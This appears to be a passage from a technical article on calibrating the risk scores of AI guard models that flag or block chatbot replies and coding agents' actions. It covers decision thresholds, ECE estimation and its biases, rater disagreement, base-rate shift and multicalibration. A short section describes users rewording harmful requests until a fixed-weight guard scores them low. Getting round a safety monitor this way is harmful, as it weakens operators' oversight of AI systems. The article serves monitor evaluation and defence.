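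A coding agent's actions differ at least as much in the harm a miss can do. Suppose that half of the 300 actions scored 0.2 delete scratch files and half change a production database, with 30 unsafe actions in each half. A false alarm has a loss of 1 for either kind of action, but a miss has a loss of 1 for scratch files and 99 for the database, so the blocking thresholds are 0.5 and 0.01. Allowing the deletions and blocking the database changes gives a total loss of 30 + 120 = 150, compared with 240 for blocking all 300 actions and 3,000 for allowing them all. An operator could tune a separate threshold for each ratio of losses, but tuning many of them would mean working out most of the calibration curve anyway.

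The 20% has to hold for deletions and database changes separately, so calibration over all actions isn't quite enough here either. The costs are also uncertain. Elkan's *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) refers to his work with Bianca Zadrozny on cases where both the cost and the probability have to be estimated for each new example.

Ranking also fails when scores come from several guard models. Suppose that only 2% of the shell commands one model scores at 0.60 are unsafe, while 30% of the web requests another model scores at 0.30 are unsafe. Each model may rank its own cases perfectly, but reviewers who work through a shared queue from the highest score down will see those shell commands before the riskier web requests.

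The average of two guard models' scores for the same action needs recalibration even when both models are calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. For example, averaging the scores of the three groups of actions with the constant score of 0.21, which is also calibrated, gives 0.115, 0.205 and 0.455, but the shares of unsafe actions are still 2%, 20% and 70%. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that averaging can still help if the individual forecasts are overconfident, because it pulls them towards the middle.

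Counting unsafe actions is a less clear-cut failure, because an operator who knows the false alarm and miss rates can correct the count. The correction, which Dobi and colleagues apply to labelling errors, subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of actions flagged, then divides by the share of unsafe actions caught minus the false alarm rate. At a threshold of 0.1 this gives (0.500 − 0.380) / (0.952 − 0.380), or 21%, which is the correct share. But both error rates must still hold for the new actions, and the total doesn't show where the risk lies.

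### How much miscalibration can cost

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) bounds the extra loss from treating miscalibrated scores as probabilities. The paper scales losses so that a false alarm counts as τ and a miss as 1 − τ, which makes τ the best threshold for a true probability. In a group of actions with score p and an unsafe share f, the average loss is τ(1 − f) from blocking and (1 − τ)f from allowing, a difference of f − τ. The operator chooses wrongly only if τ lies between p and f, and then the gap between f and τ is at most the gap between f and p. Averaged over all groups, the extra loss is therefore at most the ECE.

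For the inflated scores and τ = 0.1, only the lowest group is on the wrong side of the threshold. Its share of unsafe actions is 0.02, so each wrong block adds 0.08 to the expected loss. Half of all actions are in this group, so the average added loss is 0.04, far below the ECE of 0.558. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example with no added loss. Events forecast at 0.4 happen 20% of the time and events forecast at 0.6 happen 80% of the time, so the ECE is 0.2, but anyone with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as they would with the true probabilities.

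Because people with other thresholds may still lose, Hu and Wu define Calibration Decision Loss as the most anyone could gain from recalibration, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.1, the worst-affected decision-maker therefore loses between 0.01 and 0.2 per case.

Swap regret is the amount someone could have saved by consistently replacing one action with another, such as allowing everything they had blocked. Foster and Vohra showed in the late 1990s that scores are calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, whatever their costs. A single operator can have no swap regret and still lose money because the scores are miscalibrated. With costs of 1 and 9, the inflated scores lead the operator to block everything, which costs 790. Allowing everything would cost 1,890, so the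 operator has no swap regret, but recalibration would still save 400 by separating the groups. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses a finer definition, in which the replacement may depend on the score and swap regret equals the gain from recalibration.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores with the simpler alternative of acting on the base rate every time. The table gives the total loss for the 1,000 actions.

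| Cost of a false alarm and a miss | Threshold | Calibrated scores | Base rate of 0.21 for all | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.1 | 390 | 790 | 790 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 130 | 210 | 790 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 210 | 210 | 1,210 |

No operator does worse with the calibrated scores than with the base rate. With the inflated scores, the operators in the last two rows would do better without the guard model. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibrated forecasts never leave any decision-maker worse off than the base rate would, while optimising the Brier score alone can't guarantee this. Calibration isn't necessary for this guarantee, however. Hu and Wu describe forecasts of 1/4 for events that never happen and 3/4 for events that always do, which are miscalibrated but never worse than the base rate. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) studies whether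 a single forecasting algorithm can achieve the best possible regret rate for every proper loss at once.

These guarantees help an operator only if the operator can measure the calibration error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can both cover everyone who acts on the exact scores and shrink to zero on ever larger samples from a calibrated model. This is because when no two cases share a score, someone looking back could replace every score with the actual outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated model seems to leave room for improvement.

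Rossellini and colleagues get around this by considering only remappings that preserve the order of the scores. They point out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, is the largest total difference between outcomes and scores over any range of scores, divided by the number of all cases. The loss compared with the best order-preserving remapping is at most twice this error. Bairaktari and colleagues consider the restriction arbitrary and instead have decision-makers round each score to a grid before acting. A new measure bounds the swap regret of these decision-makers, and it can be estimated almost as fast as any such measure can be. For an operator with a single threshold and a guard model whose higher scores mean higher risk, considering only order-preserving remappings sacrifices very little.

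All these limits are weak when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a guard model gives every action a score of 0.011. Its ECE is only 0.01, but the threshold for blocking is also 0.01, so the operator blocks every action, which does about ten times as much harm as allowing them all.

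## Unsafe by whose judgement, and among which cases

The example of the 1,000 actions assumed that reviewers could tell which actions were unsafe and that later actions would be of the same kind, but a real operator can't count on either. A score of 0.2 can be a true probability only of a particular event in a particular population, and people who use guard models have several events in mind.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cruel joke about a politician, and a guard model scores the reply 0.2. The score could mean that a fifth of replies with this score break the company's written policy. It could also mean that a fifth of people would call this reply unsafe. If the chatbot has only written the first ten words, it could mean that the finished reply has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. A score calibrated for one of these events can be far off for the others.

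### Policy labels and ordinary readers

Test sets for guard models usually give each text a single label, as if anyone applying the policy would reach the same verdict. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured how much the label depends on who gives it. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A trust and safety expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. Then 123 people in the United States each rated all 350. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings per conversation.

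The expert label differed from the majority of the raters in 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. The share of unsafe conversations is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the expert labels than by the majority vote, and scores calibrated on the expert labels would be too high by the same amount, on average, as predictions of the majority's verdict. No recalibration could make the scores right for both. People would probably disagree less about ordinary conversations, since the ones in this sample were meant to be provocative.

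The proportion of ratings that count as unsafe depends on the questions asked as well as on who answers them. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions, which covered misinformation and brand promotion as well as violence and hatred. By this rule, 33% of all ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure". Counting "unsure" as unsafe would raise the 33% to 39%.

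Language models used as judges also disagree with human labels. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,000 chatbot responses, about half of which the dataset labels unsafe. GPT-5 flagged nearly all of the responses labelled unsafe, but also 41.4% of those labelled safe. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 39.2% of the responses labelled safe, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged 49.0%. Overall, GPT-5 judged about 70% of the responses unsafe, compared with about 50% in the dataset. We can't tell from these results whether GPT-5 is too strict or the dataset too lenient, but a guard model's scores can't be calibrated to both sets of labels.

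### The share of people who would call it unsafe

When people disagree, a developer could ask the guard model to predict the share of people who would call a text unsafe. The usual calibration test doesn't work for this. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem on a language task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset has 100 votes for each pair of sentences, and its makers had selected pairs on which people were divided.

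Baan and colleagues imagined an oracle that gives the exact share of votes for each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75% because the voters are divided. This gap gives the oracle an ECE of 0.25 when measured against the majority label. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on the task, had a better ECE of 0.14, or 0.03 after temperature scaling, even though the oracle predicts the votes perfectly.

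The same would happen with a guard model. Suppose 20% of people would call each of 300 messages unsafe. A score of 0.2 is exactly right for every message, but the majority label is "safe" for all 300, so judged by those labels the score should have been 0.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the prediction with the votes case by case. For a guard model with two labels, their strictest measure is the absolute difference between P(unsafe) and the share of people who say "unsafe". On the sentence task, temperature scaling reduced the average difference only from 0.26 to 0.22, even though it had nearly eliminated the ECE. It made both very large errors and near-zero errors less common.

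This kind of test needs many raters per case. If 20% of people would call a message unsafe, the share in a random panel of five has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points in a panel of 104. Aroyo and colleagues note that most labelling projects use only three to five raters. Giving each message to one randomly chosen rater is cheaper, and about 60 of the 300 messages would be labelled "unsafe", which matches the score of 0.2. But the count would be the same if everyone objected to 60 of the messages and nobody objected to the other 240, so single votes can test calibration across a group of messages but not the prediction for each one. Adding raters also doesn't settle whose views count, because the share may differ between countries or age groups.

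### The chance that an unfinished response ends unsafe

A guard model that reads a chatbot's answer as it is generated could stop the answer before the harmful part. To do this, it has to predict whether the answer will become harmful. For example, the opening "Sure, here is how to" is harmless in itself but may well lead to something dangerous.

Huang and colleagues built ProbGuard to predict this event. They define the risk after k tokens as

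C_k = P(the judge calls the full response unsafe | the prompt and the state of generation after k tokens).

A chatbot picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same opening, or prefix, can lead to many different responses. To estimate C_k, Huang and colleagues let the chatbot continue each prefix 16 times, for up to 512 tokens, and labeled each result with CalibEval, a judge model they trained themselves. If 4 of the 16 responses are labeled unsafe, the estimate is 0.25. According to its Hugging Face page, CalibEval is a classifier based on RoBERTa that labels a response unsafe when its own score is above a default threshold of 0.5.

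ProbGuard is a language model trained with log loss to predict these estimates. At each step, it reads the 50 most probable tokens, weighted by their probabilities, rather than only the chosen token. Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods, using prompts from three safety datasets and responses from three chatbots, for nine combinations in all. The table gives each method's average over the nine combinations after ten tokens.

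| Method | What it assesses | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | How the response will end | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | The response so far | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| ShieldGemma | Finished text | 0.148 | 0.134 |
| SCM | The response so far | 0.156 | 0.136 |
| ShieldHead | The chatbot's internal states | 0.171 | 0.273 |
| Verbalized confidence | A model's stated confidence | 0.183 | 0.196 |
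| Qwen3Guard | Finished text | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| GPT-oss-safeguard | Finished text | 0.203 | 0.231 |
| P(True) | A model's confidence in an answer | 0.276 | 0.283 |
| XGuard | Finished text | 0.281 | 0.315 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Finished text | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Linear probe | The chatbot's internal states | 0.519 | 0.597 |
| PolyGuard | Finished text | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| TPCs | The chatbot's internal states | 0.585 | 0.592 |

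ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations. ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one of them (0.0942 against 0.0989, for Llama 3 on the SEval dataset), although the abstract claims that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine.

The comparison gives ProbGuard an advantage because most of the other methods were not built to predict how a response will end. If a guard model for finished text gives "Sure, here is how to" a score near 0, it is right about those words, but the score counts as an error in the table if most continuations are unsafe. ProbGuard also learned from the same judge that supplied the test targets. The results are good evidence against reading an ordinary guard model's score on ten tokens as a forecast, but they don't show that the same model is miscalibrated on finished text.

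One of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the training target matters more than the richer input. They trained a version of ProbGuard on the same targets but with ordinary tokens as input. On one dataset, its Brier score averaged 0.017 over the three chatbots, compared with 0.014 for the full ProbGuard and 0.106 for Qwen3Guard-stream.

The Brier scores in the table aren't comparable with those of the 1,000 actions either, because they measure the squared distance from the estimated risk rather than from an outcome of 0 or 1. If the estimates were exact, a perfect forecast of a 20% risk would score 0 instead of 0.16. But the estimates are inexact because each uses only 16 continuations. For one chatbot and dataset, they typically differed by 0.071 from estimates based on 128 continuations. The square of that difference is about 0.005, roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score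 of 0.0141 for the same chatbot and dataset.

The risk also depends on the chatbot and its settings. Sampling at a lower temperature would change which continuations are likely, and a response that becomes dangerous only after the 512-token limit counts as safe.

### When unsafe actions become rarer

Even with the event fixed, a score that is right in one population can be wrong in another. Suppose the guard model with calibrated scores of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 moves from work in which 21% of actions are unsafe to work in which only 1% are. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that an action is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. Bayes' rule gives, for a base rate b,

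odds of unsafe, given the score = [b / (1 − b)] × [P(score | unsafe) / P(score | safe)].

Assume that each class keeps its score distribution. Two thirds of the unsafe actions still score 0.7, for example, and 62% of the safe ones still score 0.02. Then the last factor stays the same, and a new base rate b′ changes only the first one:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

The base-rate odds fall from 0.21/0.79 = 0.266 to 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, so every group's odds are multiplied by 0.038. For the actions scored 0.2, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0095, a probability of 0.9%. The correction subtracts 3.27 from every action's gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. The table shows the result for 100,000 actions, with rounded counts.

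| Score | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe share at a 21% base rate | Unsafe share at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 61,405 | 2% | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 286 | 30,076 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 667 | 7,519 | 70% | 8.1% |

AUROC is still 0.877, and the false alarm and miss rates at each threshold are the same as before, because neither class's score distribution has changed. Someone who monitored only these three measures would notice nothing, even though 92% of the actions flagged at a threshold of 0.5 are now safe, up from 30%.

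The change reverses the operator's decisions. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, blocking is better than allowing only when the risk is above 10%. The operator should now allow actions scored 0.2, and even those scored 0.7, because their risk is below that limit. Continuing to block every action with an uncorrected score above 0.1 would produce a total loss of about 38,000 per 100,000 actions, compared with 9,000 for allowing everything.

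*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same correction for any number of classes. Its motivating example is a medical study that deliberately recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, though the disease is much rarer outside the study. Test sets for guard models are often similarly balanced between unsafe and safe examples.

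Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate the new base rate without labels. The method starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects every score for that estimate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate, and repeats the last two steps until the estimate stops changing. On the 100,000 actions, the estimate would move from 21% to 13.0%, then to 9.1%, and eventually to 1%.

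In a simulation with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of both classes, the method's average estimate was 14.7% when the true base rate was 10%. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true base rate. But the simulation included no base rate below 10%, and an error of a few percentage points would matter far more if only 1% of actions were unsafe.

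Both the correction and the estimate fail when the score distributions within the classes change. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* deals with one cause, a change in the mix of subclasses. If the unsafe actions in the new work were all of a kind that scores 0.2, then 3.2% of the actions scored 0.2 would be unsafe, rather than 0.9%, and none of those scored 0.7 would be. Users who try to get unsafe requests past a guard model cause a similar change by looking for wordings that score low.

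In other cases the scores remain calibrated, and correcting them for the new base rate would miscalibrate them. An agent's work may become less risky overall only because it edits more files and changes fewer databases, while the risk of each kind of action stays the same. If the scores reflect those risks, they need no adjustment even though the base rate has fallen.

An operator can't always tell from unlabelled scores which of these has happened. The scores of the 100,000 actions in the table add up to about 13,000. If the scores are still calibrated, about 13,000 of the actions are unsafe. If instead each class has kept its score distribution, 1,000 are unsafe. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, so the operator has to label a sample to find out which is right.

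### What 0.2 means for a single action

Asking another 100 people can test a claim that 20% of people would object to a message, and generating another 100 continuations can test ProbGuard's forecast for a prefix. Repeated review can't test a score of 0.2 for a finished action judged under a fixed policy, because each review should give the same verdict. The score may have been right whether that verdict is "safe" or "unsafe".

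One response is to look at similar actions, but the answer depends on which similarities count. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses the chance that a man called Sam will die within the next 12 months. An insurer could look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or among those who also share his diet and smoking habits. Each choice gives a different rate. Adding details makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until he is the only member left. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

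When a guard model scores a coding agent's plan to drop a database table, the risk that score implies depends on the comparison group. Among all actions with the same score, 20% might be unsafe. The share might be 35% among database changes with that score, and 5% among those made just after a successful backup. Each number could be correct for its group, but none is the one true risk of dropping this table.

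Dawid's earlier paper on weather forecasts, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), argues that forecasters can do without a "true" probability of rain on a given day. Calibration compares forecasts with what happened over many days, which need not be alike, so it doesn't determine the probability for any one of them. Dawid's later paper considers a very demanding version, in which forecasts must match the frequencies in every subset of days that could be picked out using the forecaster's own information. Any two sets of forecasts that pass this test must agree more and more closely in the long run. But changing the forecasts for a few particular days would not affect long-run frequencies, so even this test can't determine the right probability for a single day.

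An operator can still use 0.2 as the risk of a single action if they know nothing relevant that the score doesn't already reflect. If they also know that the backup failed, the frequency of unsafe actions among all those scored 0.2 is no longer the best estimate of that action's risk.

### Calibrated overall and wrong in a subgroup

Suppose that 200 of the 300 actions scored 0.2 are file edits, of which 10 are unsafe. The other 100 are database changes, of which 50 are unsafe. The score is calibrated because 60 of the 300 actions are unsafe, but the risk is 5% for the file edits and 50% for the database changes. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 9, blocking all 300 actions gives a total loss of 240. Blocking only the database changes gives a total loss of 140, with 50 from false alarms and 90 from the ten unsafe file edits that are missed.

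*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem as a question of fairness. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but far too low for its most reliable borrowers. Checking calibration separately for each large group, such as each race or gender, wouldn't reveal this error.

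Their remedy, multicalibration, starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. Within each group, the average true probability among members with a given score must be within a small margin α of that score, with a few exceptions allowed. For a coding agent, the groups might be database changes, actions late in a session, and database changes late in a session. The guard model above fails for database changes, because half of those with a score of 0.2 are unsafe.

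Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that calibration for every possible group would require essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample. They therefore limit the collection to groups that a simple computation can pick out from the available data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. This excludes groups that someone can identify only after the outcomes are known, such as "the actions that turned out to be unsafe". No forecast could be calibrated for such a group unless it was already certain and correct.

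With this limit, multicalibration is achievable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a group in which the predictions are off and corrects them. Their first, crude bound on the number of labelled examples it needs is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. They go on to improve this bound, but it already shows that the number of groups matters little. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles it. Small groups are much more expensive, because halving γ multiplies the bound by 64. The algorithm can also start from an existing model's predictions and make them multicalibrated without increasing their average squared distance from the true probabilities.

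The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. If the collection leaves out actions that follow a failed backup, and no combination of its groups isolates those actions, their scores could still be badly wrong.

### Users who adapt to the guard

The cases discussed so far have not depended on the guard model. But users who want a harmful answer will reword a blocked request, and may keep rewording it until it scores low. The typical case with a score of 0.2 then changes because users are responding to the scores.

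Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who picks the sequence of outcomes. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature can always produce a sequence on which the forecasts do badly. For example, suppose the opponent sends something unsafe whenever the guard model is about to give a score below 0.5, and something safe otherwise. All the low-scoring cases are then unsafe and all the high-scoring ones are safe, so every score is wrong by at least 0.5.

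Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who may randomise can avoid this. If the forecaster chooses at random between scores just below and just above 0.5, the opponent can't know which score to contradict. With a suitable way of choosing, the forecasts come arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the opponent in this line of work as someone who adapts and sees everything the forecaster does except the random draws. They report that the calibration error of several randomised methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts.

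A guard model with fixed weights has no such guarantee. It always gives the same input the same score, so a user with access to the scores can search for a harmful request that scores 0.02. Foster and Vohra's forecaster also keeps adjusting to past outcomes, which an operator often doesn't learn. A blocked action never runs, and unless someone reviews it, there is no record of whether it was unsafe. The operator would need to keep reviewing a sample of both blocked and allowed cases under the same policy.

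Even with full feedback, the guarantee ensures little resolution, because a constant score, like the 0.21 given to every action, can also be calibrated. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who is right every day. Rewording a request would not lower a constant score, but the operator could not use that score to identify harmful requests.

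## How calibration is measured and how the measures mislead

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed from a guard model's scores on a labelled sample. ECE can be well above zero when the model is perfectly calibrated, and exactly zero when it is badly calibrated.

### Computing ECE

Real guard models rarely give two cases the same score, so analysts divide the scores into ranges, called bins, and treat each bin as a group. For bin b, let n_b be the number of cases, s_b their average score and f_b the share that is unsafe. With N cases in total,

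ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |f_b − s_b|.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) gives this form for classifiers with two labels. The table applies it to 1,000 invented messages.

| Scores | Messages | Average score | Unsafe | Share unsafe | Gap | Gap × share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 0.05 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
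| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.073, so scores and frequencies differ by 7.3 percentage points on average. Some researchers use the squared calibration error, which is the miscalibration term in Murphy's formula. Here it is 0.0085, and its square root is 0.092.

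### Wide bins hide errors

Suppose the analyst merges the first two bins. The first has 18 more unsafe messages than its scores imply and the second has 10 fewer, so the merged bin has only 8 more. The ECE drops from 0.073 to 0.053, although no score or label has changed. With a single bin for all 1,000 messages, it would be 0.037.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning never makes the measured calibration error larger than the true error, but can make it much smaller. For any choice of bins, they construct a case in which the measured error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. Within each bin, the true risk is far above the score for some inputs and far below it for others, and these differences cancel when averaged.

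They also found a less extreme version of this in practice when they recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, a common choice, the calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

Estimating calibration error requires assumptions, even with unlimited data. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state a theorem that covers every estimator of the squared calibration error. If a model can give any score in some range around c, then for each estimator there is a relation between scores and outcomes that makes the average estimate wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to that. For c = 0.5 this is 0.125, whatever the sample size.

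Calibration can't be measured at a single exact score because no two cases share one. Suppose half the cases scored close to 0.5 are unsafe. Each of them may have had a 50% risk, or half of the exact scores near 0.5 may always go with unsafe cases and the other half with safe ones. The labels would look the same either way. Every estimate of calibration therefore depends on the assumption that cases with similar scores have similar risks. This is reasonable for most guard models, but a calibration test can't prove it.

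### Small samples exaggerate errors

Narrow bins contain few cases, so chance produces gaps between scores and observed rates even when the scores are right. The calibrated guard model scored 500 actions 0.02, 300 actions 0.2 and 200 actions 0.7. In a new batch of the same size, the number of unsafe actions in the 0.2 group would differ from the expected 60 by about 5.5 on average. The 0.02 and 0.7 groups would miss their expected counts by about 2.5 and 5.2. ECE ignores the direction of each miss, so the misses add up, and the average ECE is about 13.2/1,000, or 0.013, even though the true value is 0. With 100 actions in the same proportions, the average would be 0.041.

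Chatterjee and Barber work out this bias for a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins of equal width and n cases, the average measured value of the squared calibration error is

K/(6n) × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^n].

The factor in brackets is close to 1 when each bin has many cases. With ten bins and 200 cases, the squared error is 0.0083. Its square root is 0.09, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by about nine percentage points. Doubling the number of bins would double the squared error, and doubling the number of cases would halve it.

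In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias under more realistic conditions. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, then generated artificial data from those curves so they knew the true error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because chance can only increase the measured gap in a bin when the true gap is zero, whereas it is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to widen it.

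This bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. The true error wasn't known, so the comparison depends on how well their fitted curves describe the classifiers.

### Equal width or equal mass

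The bins in the table have equal width. Equal-mass bins would each hold the same number of cases. The choice matters for guard models because their confidences cluster together. Liu and colleagues found that, on one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%. With ten equal-width bins, most of the prompts therefore fall into one bin, and the few others are spread thinly over the rest.

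In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins consistently had less bias. The two kinds of bins can also give noticeably different results on real data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured language models' confidence on a test of general knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the confidence scores clustered on a few values, the two ECEs differed by up to 0.037. On a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was usually below 0.01.

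But the choice doesn't always matter. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark of content moderators, computed the ECE of six general-purpose models both ways on about 1,400 items, and the two results never differed by more than 0.003.

Different versions of ECE can rank the calibration of two models differently. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) recalibrated an image classifier in two ways, once with all ten classes together and once with each class separately. Each method did better on the measure that resembled it. The first had the lower error under the usual ECE (0.0070 versus 0.0132), and the second had the lower error when they measured each class separately (0.0189 versus 0.0212).

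### Estimators with less bias

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major measures, many of which try to avoid the problems of binning. A simple correction, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would be expected to produce:

(f_b − s_b)² − f_b(1 − f_b)/(n_b − 1).

If 66 of the 300 actions scored 0.2 are unsafe, the squared gap is 0.0004 and the correction is 0.0006, so chance could explain the whole gap. If 90 are unsafe, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is only 0.0007, so most of the gap remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than the number itself. The correction can't recover errors that cancelled within a bin.

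Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until a bin with higher scores has a lower share of positive cases than the one before it. The method assumes the true risk rises with the score. In their simulations, it had the least bias for realistic, miscalibrated models, but the subtraction described above did better for perfectly calibrated ones.

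Chatterjee and Barber estimate calibration error without bins. They sort the cases by score, compute each case's error (outcome minus score), multiply the errors of neighbouring cases and average the products. If the scores are calibrated, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so the products also average zero. If two neighbouring scores are both 0.1 too high, the product of their errors averages 0.01, which is the squared calibration error. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

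They also tested it on four models that judge whether an Amazon review is positive, and it came closer to the reference value than the binned measures did. The reference value was itself an estimate, from a corrected binned measure applied to 50,000 reviews.

Smoothing avoids bins but still requires a choice of scale. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses a smoothed reliability diagram by Błasiok and Nakkiran, in which the frequency at each score is a weighted average of the labels at nearby scores. The paper sets the smoothing width to 0.1. For a guard model, this width would blend cases scored 0.001 with cases scored 0.05, even though the second score is 50 times the first.

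*V-ECE* (2026) fits a classifier that predicts the outcome from the score. To estimate ordinary ECE, the classifier only has to identify whether the true risk is above or below the score. When it gets this wrong, the error in the estimate is proportional to the gap between the true risk and the score, so mistakes about nearly calibrated scores have little effect.

### How many labelled cases are enough

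Suppose 100 actions score 0.2 and reviewers find 20 of them unsafe. The standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points, on each side. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, an analyst needs about

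n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled cases. The table sets the margin at half the rate, so a true rate of 2% would be measured as somewhere between 1% and 3%.

| True rate | Margin | Labelled cases | Expected unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | about 60 | 12 |
| 2% | 1 point | about 750 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 15,000 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 points | about 154,000 | 15 |

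For rare events, the sample must be large enough to contain about 15 unsafe cases. Very low scores are therefore the hardest to check, and what a guard model lets through usually depends on them. Even if reviewers find nothing unsafe among 3,000 actions, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%.

The cases used to check a score must all have that score. An operator can label more cases from one range of scores than from another without distorting the observed frequencies of unsafe cases, as long as the cases within each range are chosen at random. But the expected calibration error (ECE) must then weight each bin by its share of all cases, not its share of the labelled cases.

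ECE also changes little when very low scores are wrong by a large factor. Suppose a guard model gives 95% of an agent's actions a score of 0.001, but 1% of those actions are unsafe. The scores are ten times too low, yet this adds only 0.95 × (0.01 − 0.001), or about 0.0086, to the ECE.

Checking calibration across the whole scale takes many cases too. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test for miscalibration that wrongly rejects a calibrated model 5% of the time. The test needed more than 10,000 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 cases, it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Once the bins are fine enough to show the error, using four times as many requires twice as many cases, according to the approximation in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026).

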